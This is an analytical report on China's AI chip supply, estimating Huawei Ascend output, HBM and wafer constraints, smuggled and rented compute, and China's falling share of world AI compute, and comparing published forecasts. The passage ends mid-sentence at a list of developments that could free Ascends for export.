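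By 2030, the supply of HBM wafers matters most, followed closely by how much computing power Huawei can pair with each terabyte of HBM. SMIC's expansion, which gets more attention than either, affects the middle case only if yields are so poor that SMIC runs out of wafers.

### What Epoch AI's model adds

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce around 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, about 1% of the nearly 100 million it projects for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

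The high case gives almost the same result. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about how much of the HBM goes to Huawei, the company would produce about 950,000 H100e from chips with HBM in the high case, but only about 560,000 in the middle case. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore reasonable if CXMT keeps to SemiAnalysis's schedule and its yield reaches about 50%, but the delays of 2026 make the estimate look optimistic.

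Epoch AI also tests an extreme smuggling scenario. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese factories in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative, and more than $120 billion at three times that price. Huawei probably couldn't make enough logic dies to use all the smuggled memory. Even at the better of the two defect densities, it would need about 90,000 SMIC wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire projected advanced capacity for 2027.

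Epoch AI considers an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12–18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028. Some estimates put China's total at only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by 2030, and Nvidia's production will probably grow between 2028 and 2030.

The model divides Nvidia's lead into two factors:

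$$\text{compute gap} = \frac{\text{Nvidia's usable HBM}}{\text{Huawei's usable HBM}} \times \frac{\text{Nvidia's compute per GB}}{\text{Huawei's compute per GB}}$$

In 2026, the first factor is 73 and the second is 2.7, so Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times what Huawei can make with Chinese HBM. In 2028, the factors are 11 and 9, so the gap narrows to about 100 times. If the second factor stayed at 2.7, the gap would fall to 30 times. Nvidia's faster chips therefore offset most of what Huawei gains from better memory supply.

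Nvidia's compute per gigabyte has long been rising. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic performance doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, compute per gigabyte grows by a factor of about 1.7 in two years. Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia's advantage will grow by a factor of 3.4 between 2026 and 2028, so the historical trend explains only part of the change. Huawei's chips also contribute, because the 960DT has three times the memory of the 96 GB 950DT but only twice the arithmetic performance.

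The 2028 estimate also depends on how much memory Nvidia puts on each Rubin Ultra chip. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, while reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. If HBM limits Nvidia's production as well, more memory per chip would mean fewer chips and less total computing power, which would narrow the gap.

### Forecasts that use other measures

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, bases its forecast on the number of chips Huawei makes. The median case assumes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high case doubles each number. Even in the high case, Huawei's chips would provide only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, the figure starts below 3% and falls to 1%.

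The chips McGuire forecasts for 2027 are all Ascend 950s, so they would provide about 1 million H100e in the median case and 2 million in the high case. Both figures are higher than the corresponding totals here, 0.7 million and 1.5 million, because McGuire assumes that production keeps growing without checking whether there is enough memory. McGuire is arguing for export controls, but the generous assumptions about Huawei's output are not a sign of bias, because they make that argument harder to win.

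Forecasts of "self-sufficiency" can sound much more favourable to China. The DIGITIMES article *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) puts advanced-node self-sufficiency at 66% by 2035. This matches Goldman Sachs's forecast that China will supply 410,000 of the 619,000 wafers a month it needs at 7 nm and below. Caixin Global's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) gives the same forecast as a shortfall shrinking from 92% in 2025 to 34% by 2035.

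The 66% self-sufficiency forecast covers all advanced chips, including phone chips and AI processors, but not memory. Goldman Sachs expects CXMT to meet only 40% of China's HBM demand by 2028, Financial News reports. The forecast also counts a 7 nm wafer the same as a much denser one. China could therefore be two thirds self-sufficient in advanced wafers and still be far behind in computing power.

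Goldman Sachs may also be counting wafers differently from SemiAnalysis. Its growth rates imply that China supplied about 10,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, while Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 a month at the end of that year. The two figures would be consistent if Goldman Sachs multiplies capacity by yield, since it assumes a 23% yield for SMIC in 2026, and 23% of 45,000 is about 10,000. In that case, much of the 46% annual growth in supply would come from discarding fewer dies, as Goldman Sachs expects yield to reach 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035.

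The most optimistic forecast comes from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. Bernstein reportedly expects Chinese AI chip supply to grow from $19 billion in 2026 to $91 billion in 2028, or 104% of domestic demand. If a 950DT costs $20,000, an H100e costs about $40,000, and $91 billion buys about 2.3 million H100e. That is between the middle and high cases for 2028, though newer chips may offer more computing power per dollar. The 104% depends on how much Chinese companies plan to spend, so China could meet all of its own expected demand with output equal to about 2% of Nvidia's.

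### How earlier forecasts did

*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips. In September, Patel and colleagues called that figure badly wrong and estimated 805,000 with a model. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

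The last two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI bases its Huawei volumes on other analysts' figures. IDC's market count of about 812,000 is better support for SemiAnalysis's estimate. The Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of about four as a forecast of Huawei's chip shipments. It may have been more accurate as an estimate of how many chips Huawei could make without TSMC dies and foreign HBM, but Kessler did not describe it that way.

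By December, the US government was apparently using a much higher estimate. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), its decision to allow H200 sales reportedly drew on an estimate that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 430,000. SMIC might be able to make enough processors for a few million chips, so the officials may have mistaken the capacity to make processors for the capacity to make finished chips.

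Patel and colleagues were less accurate about 2026. They expected Huawei to make fewer than 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM, and only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with HBM from CXMT. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of the year alone, according to IDC. They had also dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for large-scale use, but Huawei then planned half its production around slower memory. Yet they were probably too optimistic about Chinese HBM. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, but Downing found no volume production in late November. Downing adds that Huawei is shipping HBM without naming its source, so the arrival of 950DTs would not prove that CXMT had caught up.

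In September 2025, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. That implies about 300,000 for 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000, so even people familiar with Huawei's plans may not have a reliable count.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Best later figure |
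|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025: Ascends in 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | About 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: Ascends in 2025 | 805,000 | About 800,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025: Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Under 1 million | 572,000 in the first half; estimate of 1.5 million for the year |
| Huawei's reported plan, September 2025: 910Cs in 2026 | 600,000 | Estimate of 430,000 |
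| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025: Ascends in 2026 | 1–2 million | Estimate of 1.5 million |
| Estimate behind the H200 decision, December 2025: 910Cs in 2026 | "A few million" | Estimate of 430,000 |

McGuire's range for 2026 has held up well, but the account of 2025 wrongly describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate. Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which looks like the figure Patel and colleagues gave for 2026.

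### Why two estimates for 2026 differ more than fourfold

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, about 25% of them, or 80,000, from domestically produced Ascends. Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e comes to about 350,000 B300-equivalents, since a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s at 8 bits. Much of the difference between 80,000 and 350,000 probably comes from which chips each estimate includes. Grunewald separately counts Ascends that foreign factories make illegally, while Epoch AI's total covers every Ascend, wherever its parts were made.

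| Chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | B300-equivalents | Chinese memory? |
|---|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | 150,000 | Probably, but not HBM |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 138,000 | No |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM | 16,000 | No |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 48,000 | Yes |

Counting only chips with Chinese HBM leaves 48,000 B300-equivalents, or about 36,000 at 4 bits. Both figures are below Grunewald's 80,000, so this more than closes the gap.

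However, counting only chips with Chinese HBM is too narrow a measure of what China can make by itself, because the 950PR's slower memory is probably Chinese too. Leaving out only the chips with foreign memory gives a total of about 200,000, which closes more than half of the gap. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026. Like Grunewald's figure, this range lies between the total for chips with Chinese HBM alone and the total that includes the 950PR.

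### Common errors

Five mistakes account for many of the misleading figures about Chinese output.

- **Counting dies as chips.** Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. SemiWiki listed them as 1.6 million "AI chips", although that many dies would make at most 800,000 chips with two dies each. The number also included dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, so it was not a measure of new production either.
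- **Treating year-end capacity as annual output.** CXMT's forecast capacity of 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 seems to imply 360,000 a year, but with steady growth from 5,000 a month it would start only 210,000.
- **Ignoring the lag from wafer to chip.** Only about 86,000 of those 210,000 wafers would start early enough to end up in 2026 chips. Wafers from late 2025 add about 25,000. Together, Epoch AI's corrections for year-end capacity and the lag cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output with Chinese HBM to a quarter.
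- **Reporting targets as shipments.** China wants to raise advanced output from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years, and one source described a further target of 500,000 by 2030, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. That second target is larger than the total supply Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2035. Even the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in estimates for 2026 are a production target, and Tom's Hardware reported that full shipments would begin only in the second half of the year.
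- **Taking one company for the whole country.** Huawei's total leaves out about half of China's domestic AI chips, though only a fifth of their computing power. Adding up every company's target causes the opposite error, because the companies compete for the same wafers. As Tom's Hardware points out, SMIC can give Cambricon more capacity only by adjusting what it has promised to other important customers.

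## Working out how much compute Chinese users have in total

Chinese-designed chips supply less than half of the compute that Chinese companies use. The companies have also imported American chips legally, bought smuggled ones and used chips in other countries, mostly by renting them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the compute from all four sources as of around the end of 2025.

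| Source | Stock in H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips used abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

These figures are cumulative, not yearly. The total slightly overstates working compute because it includes chips that have burned out. Huawei accounts for 78% of the domestic figure. That figure includes chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory, so China could not have made all of it alone.

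ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute Chinese AI workloads need, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. This method involved a lot of guesswork. Either estimate could easily be off by a million H100e, so the close match must be partly luck.

Figures from inside China are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an IDC projection of 1,037 EFLOPS at 16 bits for the end of 2025, equal to about 1.05 million H100s. ChinaTalk's count for chips inside China is 1.8 million, or 1.36 million without smuggled chips. But a government speech cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article put the total at 1,590 EFLOPS, about 50% above IDC's projection, so the Chinese figures are not a reliable check either.

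### Legal imports

The stock of legal imports is the best documented of the four, because the sellers are public companies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. H20s make up three quarters of its legal imports by number but just under half by computing power, because each counts as only 0.15 of an H100. This ratio understates the H20's value, because the chip has unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference.

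The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100 and faster memory. US licences reportedly allow up to 75,000 H200s per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*), which would allow 750,000 in total with ten approved customers.

Far fewer chips have arrived. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been restricting H200 imports to reduce dependence on US technology.

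At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 H200s. That fits a report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales, so either Nvidia has not yet recorded most of the sales or the count is too high. If the count is right, letting them in would more than double China's stock of legal imports and add the equivalent of about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

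Those chips would also be useful for advanced work. The Institute for Progress estimates that H200s nearly match Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips on many inference tasks. It also calculates that Chinese companies could build training clusters as capable as American ones at about 50% higher cost.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimate combines two others, one based on chips that went missing outside China and one based on the market for them inside China.

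The estimate from outside China starts with indictments and news investigations. In simplified form, it is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{d}$$

where $a_i$ is the compute allegedly diverted in case $i$, $c_i$ is the share that probably reached China, and $d$ is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Neither is proven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips went to China.

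The result depends mostly on the detection rate, $d$, which nobody can observe. Suppose the detected cases come to 130,000 H100e after these adjustments. Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% would imply a true total of 520,000. A rate of 80% would imply about 160,000, and a rate of 10% about 1.3 million. Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, most handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

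The combined estimate has a narrower range than either method alone, partly because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, which lets their errors cancel. But both models rely on some of the same journalism, and some chips probably appear in both, so the errors may not cancel. The true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The amount of compute smuggled each year grew from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Smugglers were handling more Blackwell chips, which are worth about 2.5 H100s each, and the US ban on H20 sales between April and July 2025 increased demand. The mix of chips also explains much of the difference from ChinaTalk's lower total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power.

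Trade records provide some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Such gaps can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third port.

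There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow.

### Chips used abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet without importing them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported in May that such rentals were legal under US law. The Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 37,500 H100e, less than 4% of the total that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies get this way. The largest uncertainty in that estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

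King calculates a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is the 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022, minus chips whose owners do not rent them out, chips sold to China, and chips that leading US AI companies use. This is the amount available for anyone to rent, so China's real share must be far smaller. The lower figure is the sum of deals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Undisclosed deals would raise the total, so ChinaTalk's figure of about 1 million is reasonable.

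Chinese companies appear able to use these chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that such use is possible because of delays in the connection to China, but this objection looks weak, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

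*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Progress, projects that Chinese users will have about 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. King's lower bound is the same number, but in H100e, and a B300-equivalent is about 2.5 times as large. The projection equals about 1.7 million H100e, so Chinese users' compute abroad appears to have grown by more than half in a year.

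### China's total and the US lead

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies bought openly, and adding other sources raises it.

| What counts as Chinese compute | Share of world total, end of 2025 |
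|---|---|
| Chips bought openly | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | About 9% |
| The same, plus chips used abroad (ChinaTalk's median) | About 14% |

In a separate analysis of customs records, Epoch AI finds that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The China share is close to the 9% figure, as expected, because both are meant to include all chips inside China, however they got there.

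The next table extends the stock estimate to the end of 2026, in millions of H100e. It uses Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and assumes that other Chinese designers together add a quarter as much as Huawei, in line with Huawei's 80% share of domestic compute.

| Source | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Legal imports | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
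| Smuggled chips | 0.7 | Not known | At least 0.7 |
| **Total in China** | **2.0** | **At least 1.2** | **At least 3.2** |
| Chips used abroad | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| **Total for Chinese users** | **3.0** | **At least 1.8** | **At least 4.9** |

Chinese users therefore have roughly 5 million H100e of compute, about a third of it outside China. Even without any newly smuggled chips, the stock inside China grew by about 60% in 2026, although some of that year's chips may not be installed yet.

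Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 the United States will have 11 times as much AI compute as China if chips are counted by the country they are in, but 8.1 times as much if they are counted by the company that runs its work on them. Under the second method, a chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts as Chinese.

The estimates above roughly explain why the US lead over China is 11 to 1 when compute is counted by location but 8.1 to 1 when it is counted by user. The 3.2 million H100e in China equal about 1.3 million B300-equivalents, so the United States, with 11 times as much, has about 14.3 million. Chinese users have another 670,000 abroad, which brings their total to about 2 million. If US users had only the 14.3 million at home, the ratio would be 7.3. For the ratio to be 8.1, they must have about 16 million, including about 1.7 million abroad. Counting by user therefore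 raises China's total by about 50% but the US total by only about 12%.

The US lead is larger in new chips than in total stock. IFP estimated that, without exports to China or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute produced in 2026 as China. The gap in total stock is smaller because China's stock includes Nvidia chips acquired over years. If China stopped receiving those chips, the ratio of compute located in the two countries would gradually move towards the ratio for new production.

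### Checking from the ground at Horinger

National totals are based on sales figures and models, but satellite images can show whether the data centres exist. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing power from the cooling equipment on its roofs. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the equipment inside can draw.

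Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* leaves out one group of buildings because it had very little cooling. Four others had dense cooling and looked complete. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghost images around moving fans helped show which were running. Epoch AI gives the figures for each building.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cooling on four buildings | Capacity for 286 MW of computing equipment |
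| Allow for about 76% of racks being occupied | 216 MW |
| Leave out the building not yet operating | 170 MW |
| Fill the racks with chips Huawei had sold four months earlier | 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs |
| Convert to H100e | 81,000 (90% range 36,000–141,000) |
| Compare with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee | About 7% |

The power estimate is better evidence than the chip count, because satellite images don't show what is in the racks. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, so Horinger is not independent confirmation of those sales, though it does show that they are plausible. This one campus would have taken 12% of the roughly 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

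China would need about 40 campuses like Horinger to hold the estimated national total of 3.2 million H100e, but a broad search by Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. So most of China's compute must be in smaller data centres, unless many chips are still in storage or the national estimates are too high.

### What electricity can make up for

Tian and Wen (2026) suggest in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. The Horinger campus uses about 2.1 kW for each H100e. If we assume for illustration that a B300 and its share of the server and network draw 2 kW, Nvidia's equipment needs 0.8 kW per H100e. Huawei would then use about 2.6 times as much electricity for the same peak arithmetic, which the new power plants could help supply.

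The next building at Horinger may be even less efficient by this measure. Epoch AI expects it to add 135 MW and 37,000 H100e by early 2028, or 3.6 kW per H100e. The building will use the Ascend 950DT, which mainly improves 4-bit arithmetic and memory, neither of which is included in H100e.

China can afford this extra electricity. Running 170 MW of equipment all year takes about 1.5 terawatt-hours, which would cost $75 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $150 million at 10 cents. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the operating buildings at $6.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year spread over five years. Halving the electricity price from 10 cents to 5 would save $75 million a year, about 6% of the yearly capital cost. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* concludes that the United States can build much more cost-efficient data centres, although unrestricted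 access to H200s would change the comparison.

China's cheap, ample electricity largely offsets the inefficiency of its chips but does little about the shortage of them. It lets China use every chip it can get, including inefficient ones that an operator with limited power might reject. But to match Colossus 2 with 910Cs, Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts, which China could supply, and about 1.5 million chips, far more than all the 910Cs it had sold by March 2026.

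### Which sources Washington can cut off

The US government has much more power over future supply than over chips already in China, so the table treats the two separately. It uses the estimates for the end of 2026.

| Source | H100e | Can Washington stop new supply? | Can it cut off compute already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 2.0 million | Mostly no. It can restrict foreign dies, memory, machines and materials | No |
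| Legal imports | 0.5 million | Yes, by refusing licences. Beijing can block them too | No |
| Smuggled chips | At least 0.7 million | Only partly, through enforcement | No, but owners cannot count on Nvidia for repairs |
| Chips used abroad | 1.7 million | Largely, through the licences it began requiring in November 2026 | Not directly, but it can refuse operators their next chips |

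## Estimating what Chinese chips add to world supply

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), so about 13 million of that was sold in 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, as the essay assumes, about 16 million H100e was in use at the start of 2026.

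Since 2024, the computing power added each quarter has doubled about every nine months, Epoch AI finds. That is growth of

$$2^{12/9} \approx 2.5$$

times a year. The rate applies to the flow of new chips, and it is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. At 2.5 times the 2025 figure, the world adds about 33 million H100e in 2026, and the total ever sold reaches about 53 million.

Two other figures fit that estimate. Designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, and growth of 2.5 times a year from that level also gives 33 million for 2026. Nvidia's estimated 23 million would be 70% of the total, close to its 65.5% share in that quarter. These checks probably rest on much of the same sales data, so they show consistency more than accuracy. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about 1.5 times in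 either direction and leaves out smaller designers.

### China's share of new compute

Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026, 880,000 H100e, is less than half of what Google received in the third quarter alone. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, with help from the American company Broadcom, and TSMC makes it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100e that quarter, double the quarter before. Google received about twice as many chips as Huawei makes in an average quarter (800,000 versus 375,000), and each had about four times the computing power (2.5 H100e versus 0.6).

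Huawei's output is growing quickly, but its share of new compute has fallen since early 2024.

| Period | Huawei, H100e | World, H100e | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 45,000 | 925,000 | 4.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 132,000 | 4.5 million | 2.9% |
| All of 2026 (estimate) | 880,000 | 33 million | 2.7% |

The 2024 row adds up older sales estimates from Epoch AI, which spread Huawei's shipments evenly over the first three quarters, so its exact percentage is unreliable. The fall in share is still large enough to take seriously. Huawei roughly tripled its quarterly output between the first two rows, while the world total grew almost fivefold.

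The share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies own has fallen faster. Their stock grew from about 244,000 H100e at the beginning of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI's older estimates imply that designers had sold about 1.6 million H100e worldwide by the start of that period, which puts the Chinese share at roughly 15% then. By the end of 2025 it was under 6%. Export controls on Nvidia's chips account for much of the decline.

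Adding the other Chinese designers brings China's 2026 output to about 1.1 million H100e, or 3.3% of the world's new compute. China's share in later years depends as much on growth elsewhere as on Chinese factories. The next table compares the low, middle and high forecasts of Chinese output with output outside China, which starts at 32 million H100e in 2026 and grows at one of three assumed rates.

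| Assumed growth outside China | Added outside China in 2028 | China's share in 2028 (low, middle, high) | Added outside China in 2030 | China's share in 2030 (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 200 million | 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.4% | 1,250 million | 0.3%, 0.6%, 1.6% |
| 2 times a year | 128 million | 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.2% | 512 million | 0.7%, 1.4%, 3.8% |
| 1.5 times a year | 72 million | 1.1%, 2.2%, 3.9% | 162 million | 2.2%, 4.4%, 11% |

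Growth probably can't continue at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year until 2030, because the chips would need too much power. At the 0.8 kW per H100e assumed earlier for Nvidia's B300 systems, 1,250 million H100e would draw 1,000 gigawatts. Even with the 5.4-fold efficiency gain that Nvidia claims for Rubin, one year's chips would need about 185 gigawatts. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's financing plan for OpenAI and Anthropic, one of the largest announced, covers a little over 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

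Spending forecasts also suggest slower growth. The research firm IDC expects investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $318 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion by 2029, or about 1.33 times a year. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 systems deliver 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, which began shipping three years earlier, so performance per dollar also grew about 1.33 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of nearly 1.8 times a year.

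Near-term orders are well ahead of that. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose 221% in a year, to $16.7 billion in its third quarter, and its chief executive says the AI business could double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Epoch AI's projection of nearly 100 million H100e for Nvidia alone in 2028 rules out the slowest row unless AI investment slumps. Doubling every year is therefore a sensible middle assumption, which puts China at about 1% of new compute in 2028 and between 1% and 4% in 2030.

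China would have to make about 18 million H100e in 2030 to keep its 2026 share of world supply if the rest of the world's output doubles every year. Only the high forecast, 20 million, reaches that.

These shares probably overstate China's contribution a little, because they are based on peak arithmetic. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 80% its specifications suggest. Epoch AI's measure of world capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks in many steps, includes memory and the links between chips. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. Chinese designers would need similar gains in memory and chip links to keep the share they have when capacity is counted in H100e.

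### Whether buyers outside China can get Ascends

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced the year's best-known export plan, a national AI system that would use 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day, and Huawei told Bloomberg that it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have supplied about 2,400 H100e, less than an hour of world output in 2026.

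In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to potential customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but no deals had been completed. For its more powerful CloudMatrix systems, Huawei offered remote access to machines in China because it did not have enough of them to export.

Sales data support that reading. IDC's count of Huawei chips sold in China in 2025 and SemiAnalysis's estimate of Huawei's total shipments that year are both a little over 800,000. If both figures are right, Huawei sold almost none abroad. A 5% error in either could hide 40,000 exported chips, so the comparison rules out large exports but not small ones. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department also told Congress in June 2025 that most or all of Huawei's output would go to companies in China, though his production figure was far too low.

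Chinese buyers want more chips than Chinese designers can make, so they absorb the domestic supply. TrendForce expected China's market for high-end AI chips to grow by more than 60% in 2026, with domestic suppliers taking about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Domestic vendors are also under pressure to cover up to 80% of demand. Going from half to 80% would take 1.6 times as many chips if the market did not grow, and about 2.6 times as many after another year of 60% growth. Because prices in China are rising, Huawei has little commercial reason to export chips.

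Foreign buyers also have less reason to want Chinese AI chips. Blablová and Rahman call the chips' software "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and US officials have warned companies against using Ascends.

Electricity use further weakens the case for running Huawei's Ascend chips outside China. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of data centres in ten countries and found that a 100 MW site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it opens. Huawei's Horinger campus uses about 2.6 times as much power per H100e as the B300 systems assumed here. If customers paid the same for each unit of arithmetic, an Ascend site of the same size would earn about $77 million a month. That estimate is too low for Ascends that generate answers, because memory bandwidth matters more for that work, but an operator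 with a limited grid connection would still give up a lot of revenue by choosing them. China has power to spare, which is another reason for the chips to stay there.

The 950DT also costs more than Nvidia's chips for the same amount of arithmetic. At the assumed price of $20,000, it costs about $39,000 per H100e. Nvidia's chips of the H100's generation sold for an average of $25,000 each, based on Jensen Huang's statement, cited by Epoch AI, that the company sold 4 million of them for $100 billion. The 950DT is better value for memory bandwidth, since it has about as much as an H100 and costs less. A buyer who mainly serves chatbots and cannot get Nvidia chips could reasonably choose it.

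Several developments could free Ascends for export:

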